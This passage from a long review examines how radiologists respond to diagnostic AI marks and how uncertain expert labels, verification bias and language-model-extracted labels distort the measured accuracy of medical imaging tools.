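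Radiologists reading mammograms therefore did question the software at first. They did so less as they learned how it behaved, which is what the rival explanation would predict. They cut back even though checking was unusually likely to reveal a cancer, since about 5% of the trial's cases were cancers, roughly ten times the rate in ordinary screening. But they still used the prompts. In interviews after 11 of 16 prompted sessions, they said the prompts had affected at least one decision about whether to recall a woman for more tests.

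The breast radiologists at Urbanside also seem less careless in light of Hartswood and Procter's argument that predicting a prompt can be useful, because it implies that the radiologist has already assessed the feature. *Accounts, Accountability and Agency for Safe and Ethical AI* (2020), which returns to the British fieldwork, adds that the software did not explain its prompts, so radiologists had to work out explanations from what they had seen it do. A radiologist at Urbanside who dismissed a mark on an old scar in a second may have been drawing on hundreds of earlier checks, which an observer who arrived in 2019 would not have seen.

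### Did the marks help breast radiologists?

The large US studies of older CAD suggest that its marks did not find many cancers that radiologists missed, so learning to dismiss them was probably not a mistake. The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, but radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, despite little evidence that it improved their accuracy.

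Seven of 43 mammography facilities in three US states adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but with only 156 cancers in the period after adoption, the increase could easily have been chance. The radiologists evidently paid attention to CAD's marks, because they recalled more women. Most of the extra recalls were false alarms.

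A later comparison had different results. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) analysed 625,625 mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, using CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms. They used cancer registries to identify women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening. Specificity was almost the same with CAD (91.6%) as without it (91.4%). Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way.

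The two sets of results are compatible with radiologists learning to discount the marks, but they do not establish it. Early users acted on false marks, and the extra false alarms had gone by the later period. However, the early facilities mostly used film, while the later study covered only digital mammograms, from largely different places. The effects at the seven early facilities also showed no sign of fading over roughly two years of data.

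Radiologists could expect little from checking CAD's marks. In the most optimistic case that Lehman and colleagues considered, CAD leads the radiologist to one additional cancer per 1,000 women, but the radiologist must also discount between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. At Urbanside's pace of 100 patients a day, that would mean 200 to 400 false marks a day and one extra cancer every ten working days. Spending ten seconds on each mark would take between about half an hour and an hour a day. Urbanside's software was newer and may have produced fewer marks, but time pressure and false marks are still hard to treat as separate causes, because three minutes per patient seriously limits checking mainly when there are many marks to check.

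Radiologists who dismiss the software's marks can still be influenced by it. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study by Taplin and colleagues, in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible, non-calcified lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked. In their own data, the 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. If the result is real, some radiologists were discounting the marks but were too reassured by their absence. Urbanside's breast radiologists said they would not do this, but the fieldwork could not test that claim.

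### Does the pattern recur elsewhere?

Few studies since have observed radiologists closely enough to answer this question. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* covers 44 studies, only five of which combined observation with interviews. *Holding AI to Account* (2022) uses detailed observations of breast radiologists, but they come from earlier fieldwork, including a trial of decision-support software for mammograms, so it is not a new test.

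Jussupow and colleagues studied 14 radiologists who used AI to diagnose stroke at a German hospital. According to the review's summary, some radiologists evaluated the AI's result whether or not it agreed with them, others valued it when it confirmed their findings, and a third group saw no benefit in it. They all used the same tool in the same hospital, so the kind of image and the form of the output cannot explain why they differed. Departments may have typical habits, as at Urbanside, but individual experience and confidence probably matter too.

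Hospital records give some support to the idea that experience changes how radiologists respond to AI, and not only for the worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged scans at first and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected about half the flags while others accepted nearly all of them. The overall trend is the opposite of the one the rival explanation proposes for breast radiologists, and it is what we would expect if people learn from how often a tool is right. But rejections would also have fallen if radiologists had stopped looking carefully.

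### How to separate the explanations

Researchers can separate the causes by keeping the images the same and changing how the software presents its findings. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* describes a Dutch study that did this with mammograms. The study compared ordinary marks with a system that hid each mark and its score until the radiologist queried that spot. Radiologists detected malignant masses more accurately when they had to query a spot to see its mark.

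This is good evidence that breast radiologists can benefit from CAD on the same kind of image when it does not show them every false mark. It also fits the suggestion about uncertainty, because radiologists consult the software about a spot they are already unsure about and get a score that helps them judge whether it is malignant. However, the design changed several things at once, and hidden marks cannot alert radiologists to cancers they have not noticed.

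A cleaner experiment would randomly assign breast radiologists to practise with the same software on cases where either half its marks or only one in fifty pointed to a cancer. Everyone would then read the same new mammograms with the same marks. Some would have a three-minute limit and others no limit, and within each group only some would have earlier mammograms to consult.

The explanations predict different results for such an experiment. If past experience determines whether radiologists check the AI's marks, those who practised with mostly false marks should go on dismissing them even with unlimited time. If time pressure determines it, removing the limit should restore checking in both groups. If radiologists need richer material, taking away the earlier mammograms should reduce checking regardless of their practice or the time allowed. The factors may also combine in a way that Urbanside's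 three departments could not have revealed, with a time limit discouraging only those radiologists who expect most marks to be false.

The researchers would also have to measure how closely radiologists check the AI's findings. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a pilot study with chest X-rays, shows this is feasible. It recorded how CAD changed the time radiologists spent looking at a lesion, how soon they first looked at it and how much of the lungs they covered. With cases whose outcomes are known, the researchers could also test whether extra looking improved the diagnosis.

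A useful study of bone age would show pediatric radiologists either the number alone or the same number with the software's estimate for each bone marked on the X-ray. If they examined the result only when the estimates were marked, the form of the output would be a bigger obstacle than having a single image.

An afternoon's practice is a poor substitute for years of experience with false marks, so a hospital would also need to compare its long-standing users with newcomers. If radiologists learn to dismiss the marks, newcomers should check them more often, but the two Urbanside papers report conflicting findings on whether junior radiologists used the software differently from senior ones. A hospital could follow breast radiologists who arrive from workplaces without CAD and record whether they check the marks at first and when they stop.

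## Why did five highly rated tools disappoint a hospital's own managers?

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how Urbanside's managers evaluated five AI tools to decide which ones the hospital should adopt. All five had excellent published scores, but none met the managers' expectations when tried on the hospital's own scans. As the managers looked for the cause, they came to doubt the reference answers that both they and the developers had used to score the tools.

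The researchers conclude that accuracy scores can mislead wherever experts' answers are uncertain. This is largely right, but the pilots are weaker evidence for it than they first appear, because the hospital tested both breast-cancer tools against a poorer standard than the developers had used.

### The managers and the tools

The fieldwork ran from January to November 2019, alongside the observations in the reading rooms. The 23 "managers" were board-certified radiologists, including department chairs, radiologists who led AI projects or tested vendors' products, and medically trained AI specialists. Most still read scans daily or weekly, so they knew firsthand the work the tools were meant to help with.

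The researchers sat in on 31 evaluation meetings of one to two hours each, where managers argued over the tools with data scientists and planned the pilots. They also held 22 interviews, including repeat interviews to track how people's opinions changed, and read more than 150 articles, along with regulatory filings and vendors' material.

| Tool and task | Reported score | Developers' ground truth | Pilot's ground truth | Managers' decision |
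|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour: outline three regions of a tumour on MRI | 0.79, 0.84 and 0.91 for the three regions | Outlines by one of four experts, revised and approved by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist | Explore further |
| Bone age: estimate age from a hand X-ray and rate it normal or abnormal | 0.989 | Average of three pediatric radiologists | Average of two senior pediatric radiologists | Explore further |
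| Mammography: mark lesions and score the image for malignancy | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days of the mammogram | One radiologist's reading for most cases, with pathology or three-month follow-up where available | Unclear |
| Chest triage: sort X-rays into 14 disease categories and move abnormal ones up the queue | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists | Explore further |
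| Breast ultrasound: rate a lesion that the radiologist has marked, from benign to probably malignant | 0.88 | Pathology, or a physician's diagnosis at one year | One radiologist's reading for most cases, with pathology or three-month follow-up where available | Unclear |

The bone-age tool appears to be the one whose numbers Urbanside's radiologists corrected in about two-thirds of cases. The five tools did not include the lung software or the older mammogram software from the reading rooms.

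The table uses different kinds of scores. The brain tool's scores are Dice scores, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how much two outlines overlap. For the bone-age score, a result counted as correct if it came within 12 months of the experts' assessment.

### Trust in the score

Urbanside's managers wanted AI partly because they were under pressure to read more scans at lower cost without harming patients. They first looked at each tool's published AUC, as radiologists have long been trained to do with scanners and imaging software. Vendors also presented it as their main result. Miguel, one of the managers, said he would be comfortable with a tool if a well-designed study proved it accurate.

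The comparison with human readers impressed the managers most. The mammography tool's developers reported that its AUC was 0.11 higher than radiologists', and the ultrasound tool's AUC was about 0.05 higher than the experts' average. The managers expected a tool with an AUC near 1 to give near-perfect diagnoses in practice.

AUC can't support that expectation by itself, because it only measures how well a tool's scores agree with the labels in the test set. If the labels are wrong, a tool can reach an AUC of 1 by repeating their mistakes.

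At first, the managers asked only who had supplied the labels. They looked for the number of labellers, their qualifications and their years of experience, which research articles often list in a summary box on the first page. Nadia, who was assessing the bone-age tool, was frustrated that she could not see this information. She would have trusted the tool more if the images had been labelled by pediatric radiologists who had read thousands of bone ages, rather than by college students who had just learned how. *Radiologists in the loop*, a study of how companies develop radiology AI, found that some vendors, mostly small ones, did use trained coders who were not radiologists and had radiologists check their work.

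### The pilots

The tools passed this inspection, and the managers moved on to pilots. Nadia pointed out that the bone-age tool had been tested only in the hospital that developed it. For each pilot, the managers chose Urbanside radiologists to supply the correct answers, then calculated how well the tool's output matched those answers.

The managers had to make choices that developers usually make out of sight. For the brain tool, they debated whether one person's outlines were enough or someone should check them all. In the chest pilot, they relabelled cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many X-rays would move up the queue. An enlarged heart is a real finding, but they evidently did not want every patient with one to jump ahead. The label "abnormal" in a triage tool therefore depends partly on a decision about which patients should wait.

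The results surprised the managers. When someone projected the brain tool's outlines on a screen next to the neuroradiologist's, Vivian called the tool's work "atrocious". The tool had included half the scalp and missed the important parts of the tumour. Anthony, another manager, said the discrepancies were far larger than he had expected and that he did not know why.

Lebovitz and colleagues don't report the pilots' scores, so readers can't tell whether the mammography tool fell from 0.93 to 0.90 or to 0.60, or which of the five tools did worst. The same researchers later wrote that "several" of the tools had done extremely poorly, so others may have been only somewhat worse than advertised.

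### What the readers had not looked at

The managers tried to explain the results by comparing how the tools reached an answer with how they did so themselves. Anthony wondered whether the bone-age tool had learned from a different standard than Urbanside's radiologists had. This was plausible because hospitals use different atlases and compare hands with them in different ways. The ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images of a lesion. Savannah, from the breast department, objected that it did not use clinical information she considered very important.

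The managers were most troubled to learn that, in the developers' study of the mammography tool, the radiologists had read each mammogram without seeing the patient's earlier ones. Lola explained that this was deliberate, to give an "apples-to-apples" comparison with software that also used only the current image, but that it was not even close to real practice. Lebovitz and colleagues write that radiologists consider it malpractice not to look at earlier images.

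The role of those radiologists in the study determines what this discovery undermines, but the published accounts of that role conflict. In places, the 2021 paper says they labelled the cases, but its summary of the five tools gives biopsy results as the mammography tool's ground truth. Most likely, biopsies provided the ground truth and the radiologists' performance was compared with the tool's. Lola's description of them as "readers" fits this explanation.

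If so, the missing images weaken the claim that the tool outperformed radiologists, because the radiologists had less to work with than usual. The tool's own score of 0.93 would be unaffected, since biopsies would support it regardless of what the radiologists had seen.

### Doubt about their own readings

The managers then turned to the answers that Urbanside's own radiologists had supplied. When they projected one of the neuroradiologist's outlines, Yanis said they could not move forward without a gold standard to measure the tool against. The tumour's core looked patchy, and the people in the room would have drawn it in quite different ways. Vivian concluded that the outline was acceptable under their protocol, but that the protocol itself might not be good.

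Nadia changed her mind in the same way about bone age. At first she had asked whether proper experts had labelled the developers' images. Now she said she did not know how good the experts were, how consistently one radiologist read the same X-ray twice, how closely two radiologists agreed, or whether their opinions were a good way to test a machine. Leslie said more bluntly that the standard was the radiologist's reading and that nobody knew whether the radiologist was right.

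Breast cancer was different because a better standard existed, but the pilots mostly hadn't used it. Savannah said it would take at least a year to find out whether women the tool had cleared were free of cancer, but the pilots allowed only three months, and only for some patients.

### Know-what and know-how

Lebovitz and colleagues explain these events using the distinction between know-what and know-how, which goes back to the philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Michael Polanyi. Know-what is the answer an expert states, such as "benign" or "10 years and 2 months". Know-how is the practised skill the expert uses to reach that answer. People learn much of this skill by doing and cannot fully put it into words.

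In the mammography case, the label "benign" records the radiologist's answer (know-what) but not the know-how behind it. That know-how includes comparing this year's image with last year's, weighing the patient's age and family history, ordering an ultrasound when the image is unclear, and knowing when to ask a colleague to look.

The argument is that experts know their answers are uncertain and rely on their know-how to become certain enough to act. Their profession also judges them on that know-how. A radiologist sued over a missed diagnosis can defend themselves by showing that they followed accepted practices, even though their answer was wrong. Developers, by contrast, use the answers both to train a tool and to score it. The resulting score looks objective, but it doesn't reflect the doubts behind each label or the work that normally makes an uncertain answer acceptable.

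The researchers also fear that, in the longer term, radiologists who come to rely on AI outputs may stop practising the skills that produced the labels. Neither the profession nor the tools would then have anything better to learn from. The fieldwork did not test this prediction.

The argument is persuasive for bone age and tumour outlines, which cannot be checked independently. If two radiologists disagree about the edge of a tumour, the best evidence about either outline is the method and care used to draw it.

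It fits the breast tools less well. The 2021 paper's abstract describes the labels for all five tools as the work of qualified experts, but the mammography developers used biopsies, and the ultrasound developers used pathology or a diagnosis made a year later. Judging a tissue sample also takes expertise, but a pathologist's judgment is not a radiologist's opinion of the same image.

A tool also doesn't have to work as a radiologist does to be right. Chris, one of the managers, believed that the mammography network used the texture of the image much more than radiologists could. Such a network might find cancers without any of a breast radiologist's know-how. It would still lack information, such as earlier mammograms and family history, but developers can add some of that to a tool's inputs without anyone having to put a radiologist's skill into words.

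### Did the tools fail, or did the tests?

The mammography pilot is the hardest of the five to interpret. If the tool flags a small cancer that the pilot's radiologist overlooks, the woman has no biopsy. If no cancer is found within three months, the pilot counts the flag as a false alarm. Biopsy labels miss some of these cases too, but a biopsy can prove the radiologist wrong, which is impossible in a test that treats the radiologist's reading as the correct answer.

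Stella said that both the model and the radiologist were often wrong. She could presumably tell because some patients had pathology or follow-up results. For the rest, a disagreement counted against the tool even when the tool was right. Part of its poor result may therefore reflect the hospital's weaker standard, but it is impossible to say how much without the scores.

Urbanside was not unusually careless. According to *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, projects generally have one reader label each image, and a majority vote of several independent readers is better but can still miss difficult findings. The managers also followed what they believed was common practice in published AI studies. Waiting for outcomes would have delayed every decision by a year.

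A likely cause of the brain tool's failure is that its developers had used a limited set of pristine, research-grade images, and the hospital's scans were messier. Tools can lose accuracy when they move to a new hospital even if every label is correct. The standard does not explain the error, because neuroradiologists disagree about the edge of a tumour but none of them would include half the scalp. The know-how argument does not explain it well either, because neither the developers' labels nor Urbanside's included the scalp.

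For bone age and chest X-rays, both the developers and Urbanside relied on experts for the reference answers, but Urbanside used fewer experts. If its two pediatric radiologists read hands somewhat differently from the developers' three, the difference would count as the tool's error in the pilot, which is essentially Anthony's suspicion about standards. The five tools therefore probably disappointed for more than one reason, and doubtful labels explain some of the disappointments much better than others.

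### Why three of the tools went forward

Despite the pilots, the managers decided to explore the brain, bone-age and chest tools further for possible adoption. The developers of all three had used experts' opinions as ground truth. The two breast tools stalled, though their developers had used the strongest ground truth of the five.

This looks backwards if judged by the quality of the labels, because the managers were comparing each tool with what the hospital would do without it. Vivian had just seen the brain tumour tool outline half a scalp, but called the existing way of measuring tumours "horrible" and thought almost anything would be an improvement. Bone age also had no agreed standard, and the managers hoped that working with the tool might help them improve the method. They also expected both tools to save time, though the pilots had not measured this.

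The managers accepted the chest tool because they thought its errors would be tolerable. It only reordered the queue, and a radiologist would still read every X-ray. Leslie did not mind some patients moving up unnecessarily as long as the tool did not miss urgent cases. The department chair had also already approved it.

The breast tools had no such advantages. An error could mean a missed cancer or a needless biopsy, and the managers could not tell from the pilots whether the tools would bring any benefit to offset that risk. The ultrasound tool also looked likely to slow radiologists down, because they had to draw a box around each lesion in two views before it gave a result.

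The managers had no accuracy figure they trusted, but they could still make reasonable decisions by asking how serious an error would be and how good the current method was. The decision to continue with the bone-age tool looks less sound, given the trouble the tool caused in the reading room.

### Advice to managers

In an article for business readers, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, turned the study into advice. Managers should do the following before they run a pilot:

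1. Ask the vendor what ground truth it used and why, and treat reluctance to discuss this as a serious warning.
2. Check the answer by searching technical reports for "ground truth" or "label" and, for medical tools, by looking on the FDA's website.
3. Ask the experts who do the work how they judge whether a decision was a good one.
4. Compare the two. If the vendor's ground truth comes close to the experts' own standard, go on to a pilot. If it falls short, be cautious and press for a redesign with better labels.

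The article reports that Urbanside's managers chose redesign for breast cancer and worked with the hospital's data scientists on a new tool. It states that the original tool's developers had used the judgments of a panel of radiologists, each looking at a single mammogram, as the ground truth. This contradicts the biopsy labels listed in 2021, and the article does not explain the discrepancy.

The advice is good and takes little effort to follow, though managers cannot look up the answer everywhere. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, an analysis of European law, points out that the EU's medical device regulation does not require companies to disclose the exact ground truth they used. Managers should ask the same questions about their own pilot. At Urbanside, comparing the two standards would have shown managers that the breast pilots could not overturn the developers' results.

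The article recommends that managers look for ground truth that captures experts' know-how as well as their know-what. But its ideal standard for breast cancer is pathology results and long-term outcomes, which are answers, so the remedy for that disease is better know-what. Know-how becomes important when experts' opinions are the only ground truth available. The advice then means letting the people who label the cases work as they would in the clinic, with earlier images, records and colleagues to consult.

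### What later work adds

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) take up the thesis in *Position*, though they do not test it. They cite the Urbanside study approvingly and argue that every ground truth results from choices that somebody could have made differently. In their clearest example, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain was 74% accurate. When its developers grouped the same pixels into five broader types, a newly trained model reached 92%. Neither set of labels was the true one, and which was more useful depended on what the people planning a landing needed to distinguish. Urbanside's managers made the same kind of choice when they relabelled enlarged hearts as normal.

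In *Zones of (un)certainty*, Luitse and Blanke (2026) studied how annotators produce labels. They interviewed 12 doctors and AI researchers who annotate medical data at two Dutch hospitals, and had them think aloud as they worked. One annotator, who marked calcium in heart scans, looked up earlier cases with calcium in the same place. Another, who would have outlined an area as an implant, showed screenshots to clinicians and learned that part of it was something else.

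Labelling can therefore involve a good deal of know-how, more than the contrast between know-what and know-how suggests, though the finished label does not record it. The study also shows how doubt can disappear from a dataset. A doctor labelling heart-rhythm recordings sometimes consulted colleagues, and if all three people disagreed, the doctor marked the recording as impossible to judge and it went unused. If developers do this with test cases, they remove the ones on which doctors most need help, and the tool will probably score better than it performs in the clinic. *The Evaluation Gap in Medicine, AI and LLMs* (2026) recommends reporting results separately by how far the experts agreed, which is possible only if the disputed cases stay in the test set.

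Högberg and colleagues propose building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing a model's results on each. For Urbanside's mammography tool, this would mean scoring the same output once against a single radiologist's reading and once against biopsies and at least a year of follow-up. If the tool scored poorly only against the radiologist's reading, the pilot's standard would explain the poor result.

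A hospital could test the know-how argument in a similar way. Radiologists would label the same mammograms twice, first from the current image alone and then with earlier images, records and colleagues' advice. Developers would train one version of a tool on each set of labels and compare both versions' results with later biopsies and cancer diagnoses. If the versions performed equally well, the know-how missing from ordinary labels would matter less for a tool's accuracy than Lebovitz and colleagues suppose.

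## How accurate is a tool when experts disagree about the right answer?

Urbanside's managers learned from their pilots that a tool's score depends on whose answers count as correct. Simple arithmetic shows that an AI that catches 95% of diseased patients can appear to catch only 64% when it is scored against a radiologist who makes ordinary mistakes. An AI that makes exactly the same mistakes as that radiologist will appear perfect.

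### Ground truth from strongest to weakest

| Ground truth | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology (a tissue sample under the microscope) | Whether the sampled tissue contains cancer | Anything about patients who had no biopsy |
| Follow-up (later scans, cancer registries) | Whether disease appeared within a set period | Whether it was already visible on the original image |
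| Expert panel | What several specialists conclude from the image | Whether they all misread it in the same way |
| Single reader | What one specialist concludes | Whether a colleague would agree |
| Labels extracted from reports | What a radiologist wrote at the time | Whether the radiologist was right, or left out a finding that seemed unimportant |

Pathology ranks first as a reference standard because it can show that every reader of an image was wrong. But pathologists also disagree with each other. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, cite a Spanish study of 60 melanoma cases in which agreement between pathologists was only moderate.

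The greater weakness of pathology is that few patients who looked healthy have biopsies, which leads to what statisticians call verification bias. If an AI is tested only on patients who had biopsies, the results leave out any cancers that both it and the doctors missed. The healthy patients in such a test are also unusual, because something on their images worried a doctor, and the AI may raise more false alarms among them than it would among ordinary patients.

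Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed data on 401,682 women in English breast screening whose mammograms two readers had interpreted independently. Among the 86,287 women attending for the first time, the first screen found 720 cancers. Another 172 were diagnosed before the next screen and 387 at the next screen. Biopsies prompted by the first screen would therefore account for only 56% of the 1,279 cancers.

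Some of the later cancers had probably not begun to grow at the first screen, or were too small to see. Longer follow-up catches more of the cancers that readers missed, but it also counts more new cancers against the original reading. Some women are also lost to follow-up. Quinn and colleagues had no next-screen result for 5% of the women being screened for the first time and 11% of the others.

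When experts disagree, a better scan can sometimes supply the answer. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, compares two tests of one family of commercial tools that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. Sensitivity was 92.3% when measured against two people's readings of the same X-rays, and 47.9% when measured against two specialists' readings of three-dimensional CT scans. The first test covered only 60 teeth and the two tests differed in other ways, so the review presents the contrast as an illustration, not proof.

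### How much radiologists differ

Experts disagree a great deal about lung nodules, the finding that Urbanside's chest radiologists checked so carefully. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011) describes a public database of 1,018 chest CTs for developing nodule software. Four experienced chest radiologists marked each scan alone, then looked at one another's anonymous marks and gave a final opinion, without being required to agree.

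At least one of four radiologists marked 2,669 spots as nodules of 3 mm or more, but all four did so for only 928 (35%). Some disagreements were about size or type, because a radiologist could also class a spot as a smaller nodule or as something other than a nodule. Even so, a radiologist who rejects a spot circled by an AI may often be rejecting something a colleague would have reported.

In *Assessment of radiologist performance* (2009), Armato and colleagues measured how disagreement among radiologists affects accuracy scores. Four radiologists marked 25 CTs, and the researchers built alternative sets of "true" nodules from the marks of different pairs and trios. Depending on how the researchers defined the truth, the scans contained from 15 to 89 true nodules, and the average sensitivity of the remaining radiologists ranged from 51% to 83%. A company testing nodule software could presumably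 change its software's measured sensitivity by a similar amount by choosing a different panel.

In mammography, agreement looks much better at first. Quinn and colleagues found that the two readers made the same decision about 93.6% of the first-time women. But one reader recalled 9.6% of the women for more tests and the other 8.9%, so they would have agreed about 83.3% of them even if each had picked women at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the readers achieved:

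kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.936 − 0.833) / (1 − 0.833) = 0.62

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Quinn and colleagues advise against using it for screening because it tends to fall when the outcome is rare, even if the readers are just as consistent. The raw counts are easier to interpret. At least one reader wanted to recall 10,721 of the first-time women, and both readers wanted to recall 5,179 (48%) of those 10,721. If the ground truth came from one reader alone, the choice of reader would change much of the list of positive cases.

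For chest X-rays, the most recent figures come from *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026), which describes REVEAL-CXR, a dataset for testing AI models. Seventeen chest radiologists from four countries reviewed 1,000 X-rays, with three radiologists reviewing each one. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was highest for hiatal hernia (0.809), in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. It was 0.709 for lung nodules and only 0.484 for airspace opacity, a white or hazy area where fluid, pus or blood fills the lung's air spaces.

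Kappa tends to fall when a finding is very common, and airspace opacity was present in 85% of the X-rays. But airspace opacity came last on a second measure that depends less on how common a finding is, so the radiologists probably found it harder to agree on. The label covers several conditions with unclear boundaries, including pneumonia and partly collapsed lung.

All the REVEAL-CXR kappas are probably too high, because Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with a majority vote that included that radiologist's own. The radiologists also started from the same suggested labels, which language models had extracted from the original reports, instead of listing the findings themselves.

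### When the reference reader makes mistakes

Suppose a hospital tests an AI on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The AI's true sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. The hospital doesn't know which patients have the disease, so it uses one radiologist's readings as the ground truth. That radiologist has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, and makes mistakes independently of the AI.

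| | Radiologist says diseased | Radiologist says healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 83 | 57 | 140 |
| AI does not flag it | 47 | 813 | 860 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The radiologist labels 130 patients as diseased, 85 correctly and 45 wrongly. The AI flags about 81 of the 85 diseased patients and 2 of the 45 healthy ones, so its apparent sensitivity is 83/130, or 64%. The radiologist labels the other 870 patients as healthy, although 15 of them are diseased. The AI leaves 813 of the 870 unflagged, so its apparent specificity is 93%.

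About 43 of the AI's 47 apparent misses are healthy people whom the radiologist wrongly marked as having the disease. About 14 of its 57 apparent false alarms are patients whose disease the radiologist overlooked.

The radiologist's false alarms cause nearly all of the drop in the AI's apparent sensitivity. Without them, the radiologist would still miss 15 patients, but the AI would flag about 81 of the 85 labelled as diseased, which matches its true sensitivity of 95%. Even a 5% false-alarm rate has this large an effect when most patients are healthy.

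If a second AI gave the same answer as the radiologist on every scan, its apparent sensitivity and specificity would both be 100%, yet it would miss 15% of the disease and flag 45 healthy people. A hospital that chose between the two tools on these scores would buy the second, even though it is worse.

Real tools make some of the same mistakes as radiologists, but not all of them. A faint cancer is hard for both to detect, so their mistakes tend to coincide, and an AI trained on radiologists' labels may also reproduce their habits. Shared mistakes raise the tool's apparent score, while independent ones lower it. Without a better standard, the hospital cannot tell whether the published figure is too high or too low.

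### Labels written by language models

Developers often need labels for far more scans than radiologists can reread, so they extract the labels from existing reports, increasingly with large language models. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated how errors in such labels affect tests of diagnostic AI. They created 10,000 imaginary patients, varied the labels' sensitivity and specificity between 90% and 100%, and scored AIs of known quality against those labels.

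False positive labels distorted measured sensitivity most for rare diseases. When 10% of patients were ill and the labels had a specificity of 90%, a perfect AI appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53%. In a group of 10,000 patients, 900 healthy people would be labelled ill along with the 1,000 who were, and the AI would be marked wrong for correctly leaving those 900 unflagged. The paper's abstract gives the 53% figure for a label specificity of 95%, but this is an error, as the figure at 95% would be about 69%.

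The problem reverses when disease is common. When 90% of patients were ill, labels that missed a tenth of them cut a perfect AI's apparent specificity to about 53%. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the language model's instructions to how common the finding is, and prioritizing specificity when it is rare.

The simulation may still underestimate the errors in real labels. It uses error rates of at most 10% relative to the patient's true condition, whereas a language model that reads a report can at best recover what the radiologist wrote. Chavoshi and colleagues cite a version of GPT-4 that agreed with experts 95–98% of the time on cancer findings in CT reports, but any cancer the radiologist failed to report would also be missing from the labels.

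REVEAL-CXR is one of the few projects in which radiologists checked a language model's labels against the images. OpenAI's GPT-4o listed the abnormalities in each X-ray report, and a smaller model sorted them into 12 categories. For 619 of the 1,000 X-rays, at least two of the three radiologists did not fully accept the labels. Many of their objections may have been minor, because Wei and colleagues counted "agree mostly" as disagreement. The radiologists also did not see the reports, so the count combines the models' errors with ordinary differences of opinion about the images.

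Label errors are more common for some findings and patients than for others. For *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, two radiologists checked labels that rule-based software had extracted from 1,000 reports. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1, was 1.0 for pneumothorax (air that has leaked around the lung) but 0.76 for pneumonia. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* reports that four labelling systems, including ChatGPT-4, were 83% to 94% accurate overall but did poorly on patients over 80.

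Uncertain labels may do less harm in training than in testing. In *Automated LLM Labelling Drives Multi-Label Radiography*, GPT-4o could mark a finding as uncertain, and how the researchers handled those labels when training networks on bone X-rays made no significant difference to AUC. A network can average out some bad labels over thousands of images, but in a test each one directly affects the tool's score.

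### More readers and more discussion

The obvious way to guard against one radiologist's mistakes is to ask several. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this helps. Two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays from India. When members of a panel disagreed about an image, they exchanged anonymous comments online and labelled it again. This adjudication lasted up to two rounds in the main comparison. The researchers then measured how well the two panels agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa.

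| Finding | Two single radiologists | Majority votes of two panels | Two panels after adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lung tissue | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Majority voting helped with every finding, but adjudication added little more except for fractures and fluid. Radiologists disagreed about fractures mostly because some had overlooked a subtle one, which they accepted once a colleague pointed it out. Nodules stayed difficult because the radiologists also disagreed about whether a faint spot was real and what it was. After discussing the same possible pneumothorax, one panel decided it was there and the other decided it was not.

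For fractures, counting a fracture as present whenever at least one of the three radiologists saw it worked as well as adjudication and took less work, with an alpha of 0.75. The same rule did worse than a majority vote for nodules and airspace opacity, so developers need to choose the method separately for each finding.

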